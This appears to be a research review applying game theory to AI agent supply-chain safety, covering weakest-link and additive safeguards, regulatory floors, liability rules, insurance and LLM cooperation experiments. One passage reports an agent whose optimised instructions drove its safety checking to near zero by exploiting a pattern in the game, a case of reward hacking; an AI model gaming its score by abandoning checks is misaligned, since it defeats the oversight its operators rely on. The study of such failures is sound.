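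Communication is less reliable when agents' interests conflict. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a public goods game in which agents could pay to punish one another. When the group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. The researchers attribute the fall to exploitation and punishment of the agents that had signalled cooperation. When the multiplier was 4, messages brought everyone to full contributions. GPT-4o and o1-preview also reached full cooperation with messages in that version. However, with four players, each contributed token returned one token to its owner, so agents lost nothing by contributing. The result is therefore weak evidence about safeguards that require sacrifice.

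Cobben and colleagues found a similar risk when they added a line to the scenarios saying that the other party intended to cooperate. In the games of Chicken, this raised the share of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 percent, because models that expected the other side to give way often pressed ahead. A recommendation from a neutral mediator worked better, raising the share of best outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points.

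Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Madmoun and Lahlou had some agents play shorter games that rewarded selfishness before the public goods game with punishment. Another model then wrote strategic advice based on the results. Agents that received this advice earned 27 percent less than agents that had played no earlier games. Agents that had played the same earlier games but received neutral advice, such as "consider your options carefully", earned more than either group. A supplier that gives its agent notes on past partnerships should therefore check whether those notes apply to its current partners.

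Letting agents see more of one another's behavior doesn't always help either. Ilami and Heydari varied how many of the other agents' past moves each agent could see. In the stag hunt, this made no clear difference. In a public goods game, where contributing a token left the contributor half a token worse off but the group better off, the agents did best when they saw only the group's total. Their earnings imply average contributions of about 13 of 20 tokens, compared with about 6 when everyone could see everyone else. Low contributions spread as agents imitated one another. Showing agents one another's records could therefore backfire on routes where their safeguards back each other up and each agent is tempted to do less. The experiment used only one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, so other models may respond differently.

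### Will an agent pay for a check?

None of these games involves checking anything, but Malenfant's does. Two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks loses 0.10 and gives up a simple task worth 0.35, and it can then post a warning. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing its best safe option, and both earn another 0.50 if both do so.

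If an agent without a warning picks the option that looks best (the unsafe one in the main version), the rewards give the first agent these payoffs.

| | Other agent checks | Other agent does its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent does its own task | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a weakest-link game. It is an equilibrium for both agents to check and also for neither to check, and an agent should check only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the other will. If a check deducts more than 0.15 from an agent's payoff, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because the agent does better by skipping the check even if the other one checks. If the deduction is above 0.30, the pair no longer benefits from checking. A slower or more expensive inspection tool could therefore turn a problem of trust into one of free riding, even if the agents stay the same.

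Malenfant varied the price and recorded how often five models checked.

| Model | Checks at a low price | Checks at a price of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% (price 0.15) | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% (free) | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 77% (free) | 3% |
| Fable 5 | 56% (free) | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 49% (free) | 24% |

At a price of 0.30, Sol still checked 70 percent of the time and Opus 46 percent, although an agent maximizing only its own payoff would have stopped checking at 0.15. Both gave up checking at roughly the price where it no longer benefited the pair. They may have assumed that the other agent would choose as they did, or given weight to the team's result for its own sake.

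In a second experiment, Malenfant varied the model's share of the team's reward while a scripted partner always cooperated. At a price of 0.10, checking is worthwhile only for an agent that gets at least 45 percent of the reward. Sol, Opus and Nemotron switched to checking at close to the predicted share across the prices. Fable checked in 98 percent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. Yet in the full game Fable checked only 6 percent of the time at a price of 0.15, so how much an agent checks in one setting may be a poor predictor of how much it checks in another.

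Training for good results can also remove the checks. Malenfant used an automated method to optimize Muse's instructions for the game's score. The team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while its checking rate fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in which the option with the highest visible score was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A supplier that judged its agents only by the number of incidents would have seen a perfect record until attackers changed their methods.

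### Easy coordination and shared errors

Muse's shortcut shows the danger of using copies. The two agents agreed perfectly on how to act, and both were wrong when the pattern changed. Judges built on similar language models also tend to miss the same harmful actions. Similarity helps copies settle on high effort, but it can also make that effort less valuable.

How much this matters depends on how the layers combine. Suppose two agents each guard a layer that holds 90 percent of the time.

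| | Agents fail independently | Agents fail on the same occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers must hold | 81% safe | 90% safe |
| One layer is enough | 99% safe | 90% safe |

If both layers must hold, shared errors help, because two layers failing at once does no more harm than one failing. Coordination is also hardest in this case, so copies benefit both from sharing errors and from coordinating well. If one layer is enough, copies lose most of the benefit of having a second layer. Their ability to coordinate also helps less, since the main obstacle is free riding, which Kumar and colleagues' models were poor at resisting.

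A supplier's agent may face both situations. The host's agent is the only protection against a break-in at the servers, but it is one of four against the disguised invoice. Using different models would protect better against the invoice but might make coordination harder elsewhere. Madmoun and Lahlou's results suggest that this added difficulty can be small if the agents can talk. With one-word messages, four different models cooperated almost as often as the related pairs. But their agents only had to agree on a word, and could see after each round whether the others had kept to it. The host's agent can announce that it will inspect every connection, but the other three may not find out whether it did.

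## Does it matter that the layers are built one after another?

In most of the games so far, the parties chose their efforts at the same time. But the layers of an AI agent are built in order, from the model to monitoring, which begins once the agent is running. Each company can respond to what earlier ones did, and the earlier ones can foresee that response. Building in order helps if only the lowest effort counts, but it can reduce safety if efforts add up.

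### How acting in turn removes the bad equilibria

Economists solve games of this kind by backward induction. They work out what the last party will do in every situation it might face, then what the party before it will do knowing this, and so on back to the first.

In the detailed version of the expense agent, a working system is worth 100 to the developer, 40 to the monitoring operator, 20 to the tool builder and 10 to the host, and a unit of effort costs each of them 5. Under the weakest-link rule, the monitoring operator, acting last, matches the lowest of the three earlier efforts, up to the 2.08 units it would choose on its own. The host knows this, so it matches the lower of the first two efforts, up to its own limit of 0.69. The tool builder knows the host won't go above 0.69, so it has no reason to do so either. The developer reasons the same way and chooses 0.69, and the other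 three match it.

When all four chose at once, they could get stuck at a lower level of effort, such as 0.2. When they act in turn, the developer can raise its effort to 0.69 knowing that the others will see it and do the same. Varian proves that only the best of the simultaneous equilibria remains when the parties act in turn. But the host still won't go above 0.69, so acting in turn solves the coordination problem but not the conflict of interest.

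### How the first company can leave the work to the last

Under summation, when everyone chose at once, the developer supplied all 3.00 units and the system worked 95 percent of the time. If the companies act in turn, the monitoring operator will raise the total to 2.08 whenever the others leave it lower. The host and the tool builder would be content with less, so they do nothing. The developer, acting first, does best either to supply all 3.00 units itself or to supply nothing and leave the operator to supply 2.08.

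| Developer supplies | Operator supplies | Reliability | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 87.5% | 87.5 |
| 3.00 | 0 | 95% | 80.0 |

Any developer effort up to 2.08 would only replace the operator's, so the developer supplies none and reliability falls to 87.5 percent. This isn't an equilibrium when the companies choose simultaneously, because the developer would then add to the operator's effort. Acting first lets the developer commit to doing nothing. Varian shows that when reliability depends on the sum of efforts, choosing in sequence never produces more reliability than choosing simultaneously, and sometimes produces less.

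The developer would do the work itself if its stake were large enough compared with the operator's. If a working system were worth only 20 to the operator, the operator would supply 1.39 units, leaving the developer with a payoff of 75. The developer could get 80 by supplying 3.00 units itself, so it would do that, and the system would be safer than if the monitoring operator had more to lose.

Varian advises having the party with the lower ratio of value to cost go first. If the operator had to fix its effort before the developer did, it would supply nothing, and the developer would supply 3.00. Varian adds in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* that if the two parties could bid for the first move, the one that valued the good less would win. In this example, going first is worth 13.4 to the operator and 7.5 to the developer, so an auction would put them in the safer order. But nobody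 can monitor a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer, which has the most at stake, goes first.

### Do people take advantage of going first?

*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested Varian's prediction under summation in an experiment. Each student in a pair had 17 tokens to keep or put into a shared account, which paid one of them more than the other.

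| Order | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 | 14.3 |
| Low-value player first | 15 | 13.3 |
| High-value player first | 6 | 10.2 |

Contributions fell when the player with more at stake went first, but by less than half the predicted amount. Only 7 percent of those pairs ended with the first player giving nothing and the second giving 6. Gächter and colleagues attribute the results partly to players' willingness to punish. Across their sequential games, some second players responded to a small first contribution by giving less than would have been best for themselves. An operator might likewise punish a careless developer by monitoring less, though that would make the agent even less safe.

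When Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) let players choose their own timing, players avoided the harmful order and tended to delay their contributions. AI developers have some of this freedom, because they can retrain a model after release. A developer that can still add effort after the operator chooses hasn't committed to doing nothing, so the prediction returns to 95 percent.

For the other rules, the evidence comes mostly from pairs. Harrison and Hirshleifer had their players act in turn, and the results closely matched the theory under all three rules. The order of play may therefore explain some of the weakest-link pairs' success.

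### What if later companies can't see the earlier effort?

These results all hold only if later parties can observe earlier choices. If the tool builder can't tell how much effort went into the model, the companies are in effect choosing simultaneously, even if they act months apart. This brings back the bad equilibria under the weakest-link rule, but it may help under summation. The developer can no longer influence the operator by visibly doing nothing, so the only equilibrium is again the one in which the developer supplies all 3.00 units.

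In weakest-link experiments, the order of play had only a weak effect when later players couldn't see earlier choices (Weber, Camerer and Knez, 1996, *Timing and virtual observability in ultimatum bargaining and "weak link" coordination games*).

Real companies usually see something in between, such as test results that are sometimes wrong. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight errors of observation eliminate the advantage of going first. The same logic could undermine the weakest-link result. Suppose everyone expects the developer to choose 0.2, and a test suggests that it chose 0.69. If the tool builder is certain the developer chose 0.2, it assumes the test is wrong and stays at 0.2. The developer foresees this, so it has no reason to choose more than 0.2.

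This conclusion may be too pessimistic. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) argues that it depends on assuming that players never randomise. If they can, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, as long as errors in observation are small. A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, varied the quality of the signal and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

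The cost of checking what the first company did may be a bigger obstacle. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first party leads to the same payoffs as no observation. If the second company is already sure what it will find, it has no reason to pay to check, and the first company knows this. Testing another company's model costs far more than reading a published result, but Staufer and colleagues found few published results.

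### A developer, a specialist and a regulator

Laufer and colleagues add a regulator to this sequence. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist then adapts it to a particular use, much as the tool builder turns a model into an expense agent. The regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company or both.

Once the regulator has announced the floors, the two companies agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer brings the model to a safety level g, and the specialist raises it to a final level s, which can't be lower than g. Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. Their profits are

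developer: δrs − c₀g²

specialist: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ determine the two companies' costs. Because the costs are quadratic, doubling a company's contribution quadruples what it pays.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each additional unit of safety then brings the specialist 0.5 in revenue and costs it 2(s − g), so without a floor it adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives. The developer foresees this and maximises its profit, (g + 0.25)/2 − g², by choosing g = 0.25. Final safety is 0.50 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

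The next table shows how different floors change the outcome, keeping the equal split.

| Floor | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
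| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

### Why a weak floor backfires

The floor of 0.49 makes doing nothing more profitable for the developer, even though the companies were already reaching 0.50 without it. Without the floor, a developer that supplied nothing would have a product at 0.25 and earn 0.125. With the floor, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49, and the developer earns 0.245. The specialist is willing to do this because it still makes a tiny profit.

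In this example, every specialist-only floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. The damage is greatest near the bottom of the range, where a floor of 0.38 lowers final safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the level without regulation. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by ignoring the floor and supplying its usual 0.25.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some floor backfires. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the developer's share is smaller. If the developer received a fifth of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 would backfire. In their example with a floor of 0.49, the companies learn the rule and then choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue and supplies half of the safety, but the final safety level is still 0.49.

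Free riding works differently here than in Varian's account. There, the last party to act makes up for the first party's neglect because additional safety is worth more to it when there is less safety already. In this model, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so without regulation the developer gains nothing from going first. The regulatory floor lets the developer shift work onto the specialist.

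### Why floors for both companies can help

An extra unit of safety is worth 1 to the two companies together, but the company that supplies it receives only half. Their joint profit is highest when each contributes 0.5, for a final safety level of 1. They could agree to do this, but once the developer had supplied 0.5, the specialist could raise its own profit from 0.25 to 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The developer would then earn only 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement, so it wouldn't supply 0.5.

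The paired floors make the agreement enforceable, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device". They prove that for any division that gives both companies a share, raising the developer's floor slightly, with a matching increase for the specialist, leaves both better off, so companies in this position would have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

The table also shows that a floor of 1 for the specialist alone produces the same final safety level as floors for both companies, because the developer has to contribute 0.29 to keep the specialist from withdrawing. But the specialist then earns nothing, and the companies' combined profit is 0.41 instead of 0.50. The backfiring theorem is an argument against weak floors for specialists. The case for regulating both companies is that dividing the work this way costs less and leaves each with a profit.

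Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. Weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist again backfired, while floors spread roughly evenly between the two companies could benefit both. When only the specialist had a floor, the developer invested only in performance and left safety to the specialist. In a separate example with three specialists, setting a floor for them lowered safety in two of the three products.

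### How much depends on the assumptions?

The model assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product. If they can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones, r is close to zero and the companies supply almost no safety without regulation, so a weak floor can't reduce it much. But in the version with safety alone, a substantial floor would make both companies withdraw, because they would need revenue from performance to cover its cost. A weak floor therefore risks backfiring mainly where buyers already reward developers for safety, and the lack of public information about agents suggests that many buyers can't do so reliably.

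When costs are quadratic, sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it to one company. Laufer and colleagues expect the backfiring result to hold for costs that rise with any higher power too. The result doesn't carry over to the constant unit costs in Varian's model without other changes, because with revenue also constant per unit, each company would want to add either no safety or an unlimited amount.

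Tsoy reverses both assumptions, so unit costs are constant and benefits level off, and finds that safety floors don't backfire. In that model, each downstream firm has a target for total safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves out. If the target is 0.50, a provider that supplies nothing still gets a product at 0.50, so a downstream floor of 0.49 doesn't help the provider. A downstream floor above the target raises final safety, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A floor for the provider doesn't reduce final safety either, although Tsoy warns that very strict rules could deter firms from using the provider's model or drive the provider out of the market.

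The timing of payment differs too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before the developer invests, so the specialist alone bears the cost of any work the developer avoids. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing, so if it leaves more work to the firms, its model is worth less to them and they pay less for it.

Both models are theoretical, so neither is evidence of which description fits AI suppliers better. A regulator would need to know whether specialists that receive a less safe model make up for the missing safety on their own, and whether developers lose income when they leave more work to others. If both are true, a weak floor for specialists probably does no harm, though it may not help either.

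### If final safety were a minimum

Backfiring also requires safety to accumulate, so that the specialist's work can replace the developer's. Suppose instead that final safety is the lower of the two companies' levels, and that each company's cost is the square of its own level. With the same revenue and an equal split, neither company wants to choose a level above 0.25. If the developer chooses first and the specialist sees that choice, both choose 0.25 and earn 0.0625 each. These levels also maximize their combined profit, so paired floors can't raise it.

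A weak safety floor can't backfire here, because if the developer supplied no safety, the product would have none and the specialist couldn't repair it. Whether a stronger floor works depends on what it covers. If the finished product must reach 0.30, the developer must reach 0.30 too, or the specialist can't legally sell the product. Both companies comply and still earn 0.06 each. If the floor of 0.30 covers only the specialist's layer, the specialist spends more but final safety stays at 0.25.

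For the expense agent, a weak standard that covers only the tool builder could therefore lead the developer to do less about disguised invoices, because each layer can catch what the other misses. Where both layers must work, the same standard wouldn't give the developer a reason to do less, but it would have to cover the developer's layer too in order to raise safety.

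## Which contracts, standards and liability rules lead to high safety?

The effect of liability (the duty to pay for harm), like that of a safety floor, depends on how the layers combine. A liability rule that gives the best possible result when layers add up can remove all safety when the system is only as strong as its weakest layer.

The examples below use the detailed version of the expense agent. A working system is worth $100,000 a month to the developer, $40,000 to the monitoring operator, $20,000 to the tool builder and $10,000 to the host. A unit of effort costs each of them $5,000 a month.

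### Liability when efforts add up

Under summation, the developer stops at 3.00 units because it ignores the 70 that the other three lose in a failure. Varian would charge it for those losses. Its expected payoff is then

100P(F) − 70(1 − P(F)) − 5x

and it adds effort until 170e^(−F) = 5. That gives the optimal 3.53 units and a reliability of 97 percent.

Varian's printed formula has a plus sign before the liability term, which would reward the party for failures. The correct payoff for party 1 is v₁P − v₂(1 − P) − c₁x₁. His next step, which adds the two values together, follows only with the minus sign, so the error doesn't affect his result. His weakest-link formula has the same error, which doesn't affect the result there either.

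Liability should fall on whoever can prevent failures at the lowest cost, known in law as the least-cost avoider. Suppose the monitoring operator's effort costs 3 per unit instead of 5. Without liability, the developer still supplies all the effort, spending 15.0 for a reliability of 95 percent. If the operator has to pay the others' losses of 130, it supplies 4.04 units of effort for 12.1, and reliability rises to 98 percent.

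Who receives the money also matters. Under strict liability, the responsible party compensates the others no matter how careful it was. Companies that receive full compensation lose nothing in a failure, so they make no effort, but under summation the best outcome requires none from them. Varian warns that this result is delicate, because excessive compensation can make a failure attractive to its victims, and many victims may each claim as much as they can.

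Compensation has another advantage under the best-shot rule, which has one equilibrium where the developer does all the work and another where the operator does. A fine of 70 on the developer, paid to the state, would not remove the second equilibrium. With the operator already supplying 2.08 units, the developer would earn 78.8 by doing nothing and 77.4 by supplying 3.53 units. If the developer pays the 70 to the other companies instead, the operator has no reason to act, and the developer supplies the 3.53 units.

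### Liability when only the lowest effort counts

If the developer must fully compensate the other three under the weakest-link rule, the host receives 10 whether or not the system works. It therefore saves money by doing nothing, and so do the tool builder and the operator. The system always fails, and the developer pays out 70 a month however much effort it makes. Even compensation for half its loss would lead the host to make no effort. A fine paid to the state wouldn't change the host's incentives, but the developer still couldn't raise the system above the host's 0.69.

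Varian concludes that strict liability generally fails under the weakest-link rule and that a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if its care fell below a stated level, can succeed. Suppose the level is the optimal 2.14 and the other three companies meet it. If the host also meets it, it loses 1.9 a month. If the host falls slightly short, it saves almost nothing and owes the others' losses of 160 whenever the system fails, an expected charge of about 19. Lower levels of care cost it still more.

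| Liability rule | Reliability if efforts add up | Reliability if only the lowest effort counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% at best |
| Developer strictly liable, others fully compensated | 97% | 0% |
| Negligence, with the optimal level of care | 97% | 88% |

Under summation, the stated level in the last row would be 3.53 for the developer and zero for everyone else.

Varian notes that other equilibria remain under the negligence rule, but that the legal standard gives the parties a focal point, a level that each can expect the others to choose. A known threshold seems to have served as a focal point for the students in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment.

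Whether the low equilibria survive depends on how courts treat cases where several companies were careless. Suppose all four companies are stuck at a care level of 0.2. If each can escape liability by showing that the others' neglect would have caused the failure anyway, a company that alone raises its care to 2.14 spends 9.7 and gains nothing. If the court divides the loss equally among the careless companies, each expects to pay about 35 a month. Any of them can avoid that by spending the 9.7, whatever the others do, so none of them has to trust the others to be careful too.

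### Can a court set the right level?

To find 2.14, a court would need to know every company's costs and losses. If it mistakenly chose 4.0, the companies would still comply, and the group would net 86.9 instead of 107.2. But without any standard, the group nets at most 71.1 in equilibrium. Every level between 0.69 and 4.0 improves on that, so a rough standard is still useful.

A small host that couldn't pay 160 can still have reason to comply, because the whole liability begins as soon as care falls below the standard. A host that could pay only 20 would still find it cheaper to comply, but one that could pay only 5 would choose an effort of 1.10 instead. Customers could guard against that by requiring suppliers to carry insurance or post a deposit.

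### Paying the weakest party

The negligence rule can make the host careful, but the host loses money at an effort of 2.14, so the rule can't make it stay. The standard therefore needs to come with a payment to the host or cheaper ways to comply.

If the developer paid the host 3.4 a month, the host would be as well off as it was at an effort of 0.69. The developer could easily afford this out of its gain of about 31. Since the law already enforces the host's care, the payment could take the form of a higher hosting price. The host would also be as well off as before if its cost of effort fell from 5 to 3.4 a unit.

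The developer could also help in kind, for example by sending its own engineers to secure the host's servers. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares giving a weak contributor money with supplying the good directly. Help in kind makes sense if the developer can do the work more cheaply than the host. But it also changes the aggregation rule within the host's layer. The two companies' efforts now add up there, so the host can free ride.

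Even so, the help may be worthwhile. If the developer promises to bring hosting up to 1.39 and the host responds by doing nothing, the developer pays 6.9 for hosting. If the tool builder and the operator also go up to 1.39, the developer gains 21.5 before that expense and 14.6 after it.

### Agreements between unequal parties

Caparrós and Finus reach a similar conclusion about voluntary agreements in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (2020). Identical parties choose the right level without an agreement. Unequal parties need one, but it fails without transfers. With transfers, inequality can even help cooperation, as when the developer's large stake lets it pay the host.

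Without transfers, the four companies would probably sign only a promise to do what already suits the host. Arce and Sandler describe environmental treaties like this, such as the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels. Most signatories had already met the target or were well on their way, and on average countries had made two thirds of the cut before the treaty was drafted. A safety pledge that every supplier signs at once may likewise require very little, although it could still reassure companies stuck below 0.69.

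Weaker-link problems, where larger efforts still add something, allow another kind of agreement. Arce and Sandler propose "correlated strategies", in which an institution sends the parties signals and each then acts independently. In their game with quickly diminishing benefits, one party contributes and earns 1 while the other free rides and earns 3. A coordinator could instead choose with equal chances among three options: asking both parties to contribute two units, asking the first to contribute only one, or asking the second to contribute only one. Each party hears only its own instruction. If both obey, each earns 3.67 on average.

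The agreement is fragile, though, because a party told to contribute two units expects 3.25 whether it contributes two, one or none. The coordinator would need to add a small reward or penalty to make obeying the better choice. The expense agent's client could act as coordinator, since it already deals with every supplier.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Europe has detailed duties for AI companies but no common liability law for AI. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who favours trying again. One difficulty is assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

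The EU's AI Act divides duties among companies by their role and the type of system. As Reed and colleagues explain, the developer of a general-purpose model must document its training and testing and inform the companies that adapt it. If the model poses systemic risks, the developer must also evaluate and reduce them, guard against misuse and report incidents. A business that uses a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, keep logs, provide competent human oversight and suspend the system if it has reason to suspect a risk.

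An expense agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, and the Act largely exempts systems outside its categories. The other three suppliers would therefore have few duties under the Act, though the model developer would have some. This division is reasonable for disguised invoices, where the developer's effort can replace the others', but it does little about a break-in at the host.

Financial regulation comes closer to covering the host. The EU's rules on digital resilience treat technology suppliers as critical infrastructure for banks. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected Britain to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would give them governance duties similar to those of the firms they serve.

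Reed and colleagues also criticise the AI Act because compliance can become box-ticking, which helps only if the regulator has chosen the right boxes. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find the best safeguard. But when each company is waiting for the others, a simple requirement that anyone can verify has some value, because each supplier can then check what the others have done.

In the United States, the boldest proposals focus on the developer. Three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and require models to meet government safety standards. Most measures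 would take 18 months to start, and the draft has only one Republican sponsor. The sponsors' earlier outline, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger rules.

This kind of developer liability suits the disguised invoice because the model takes an unintended action, the victim is an outsider, and more effort by the developer can make up for weak layers elsewhere. It doesn't suit the server break-in, in which the model takes no action. The developer would pay damages to outside victims, not to the other suppliers, so the host would keep its own reasons for care, but the liability wouldn't strengthen them.

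Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Neither proposal was law in early December 2026.

### Who pays in the end?

Contracts can shift liability away from the party that the law holds responsible. A developer with enough bargaining power could make the tool builder promise to cover the developer's damages, and would then have less reason to be careful. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has written two model bills for American states that would forbid this. The bill described in its *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) would make the developer of a frontier model strictly liable and void any contract that forces others to reimburse it.

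The institute's other bill is better suited to a system with several routes. The Future of Life Institute's *product liability model bill one pager* (2026) describes a bill that would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Each one's final share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm. If the bill covered hosts, a host would pay more than the developer for a break-in at its servers.

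Those shares could be very difficult to work out, especially when harm comes from an interaction between components. Companies could make this easier by agreeing on a formula in advance. For the expense agent under the weakest-link rule, an equal split of all losses would give each company a stake of 42.5, and each would then be willing to choose 2.14. They would still have to trust one another to choose it, and the host would want compensation in advance.

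Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, also raises the objection that strict liability could discourage open-source development, since developers can't control what others do with a downloaded model. The product liability bill partly addresses this, because the developer would no longer count as the manufacturer once a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The developer might still be liable after foreseeable alterations, such as retraining a model to remove its caution.

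### A stated level of care in practice

Some existing regulation works rather like Varian's negligence rule. Reed and colleagues note that European data protection law and British financial regulation require firms to achieve certain outcomes, which looks like strict liability. But once a regulator publishes guidance, a firm that followed it and still missed the outcome usually only has to correct the problem for the future. In effect, the firm has to show something close to due diligence.

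However, the level of care the law sets has to require real protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Publication is easy to verify, but a company can publish a weak protocol. If a weak protocol is enough to avoid liability, the developer has little legal reason to do more. A court or regulator would do better to check whether the developer's safeguards reached a stated result in tests.

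### Giving customers the evidence

The expense agent's suppliers could use contracts to exchange information about their safeguards. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work well, because companies want to keep some information confidential and a buyer has to know which risks to ask about. The documents the AI Act requires are also generic, so a developer can describe known biases in its training data but not how they will affect a particular bank.

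Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, recommend giving customers a component safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A component case would cover only the model, and the customer would build on it to argue that the whole system is safe. The researchers tested their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They found that frontier developers don't currently make component cases available to customers, although Google DeepMind had published a potential one for the risk they studied.

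For the expense agent, a component case would let the tool builder see which attacks the model resists and concentrate on the rest. It would also let a supplier see that its own effort won't be wasted. But Barrett and colleagues warn that companies increasingly use AI to write such documents, which can look coherent even when nobody understands them. They propose checking whether the person making the decision can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

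Suppliers may also fear that detailed records will help someone sue them. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring gives a firm evidence against itself, when it could plausibly have claimed ignorance if it had monitored very little. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), however, draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers.

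Whether a company's records help or hurt it in court depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm it causes even if it was careful, so its records mainly help prove that it caused the harm. Under negligence, they can prove that it took the required care. To encourage suppliers to share records, the law should therefore give them credit for the care those records show and treat missing records as a sign of neglect.

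### Shared protocols and benchmarks

An open protocol is a public set of rules for how programs connect. Anthropic created one, the Model Context Protocol, for connecting models to tools and data, and later donated it to a foundation. Anthropic argues that developers can build security into a common protocol once instead of repairing each product separately. This reduces the work that security takes, but under the weakest-link rule it helps only if it reduces the work for the weakest party.

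A flaw in a common protocol exposes everyone who uses it. But many people can inspect an open protocol, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Suppliers should still not make the protocol their only protection on any route.

Anthropic also notes that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injections. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintain shared benchmarks.

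A benchmark could define the level of safety that a negligence rule requires and show the suppliers what to expect of one another. But developers may train specifically for a public benchmark, and a test of prompt injections would not measure the security of the host's servers. The standards body would need to keep some of the attacks secret, replace them regularly and test every route an attacker could take.

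### Insurance and certificates

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the host's incentives. If a policy covers the host's whole loss and the insurer ignores how much effort the host puts into safety, the host has no reason to make any. An insurer that can verify effort could charge a lower premium for more of it, but the result depends on whose losses the policy covers.

If all four companies raise their effort from 0.69 to 2.14 under the weakest-link rule, the host's expected loss falls by only 3.8 while its effort costs 7.2 more, so an insurer that covers only the host can't offer a large enough discount. An insurer that covers all four saves 65 in expected claims, while the companies together spend 29 more on effort. That insurer could require an effort of 2.14 from everyone and offer discounts that leave all four better off. A joint policy works like a transfer to the host, with the insurer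 deciding what care to require.

Insurers would need evidence to set such discounts, but serious AI accidents may be too rare, and attackers' methods may change too often, to provide enough. Outside inspections could help. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But an audit of the developer doesn't certify the other layers. Where every layer must hold, the client should ask for a certificate that covers each layer and states the lowest result.

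### Changing the rule itself

The companies could make the system depend less on the host instead of persuading the host to do more. At the original efforts, an intruder who attacks the host's servers succeeds half the time. If the host stores the emails encrypted and the tool builder keeps the key, the intruder has to get past both companies. If their layers fail independently, the miss rate is 50 percent of 40 percent, or 20 percent. To achieve this alone, the host would have to more than double its effort, from 0.69 to 1.61.

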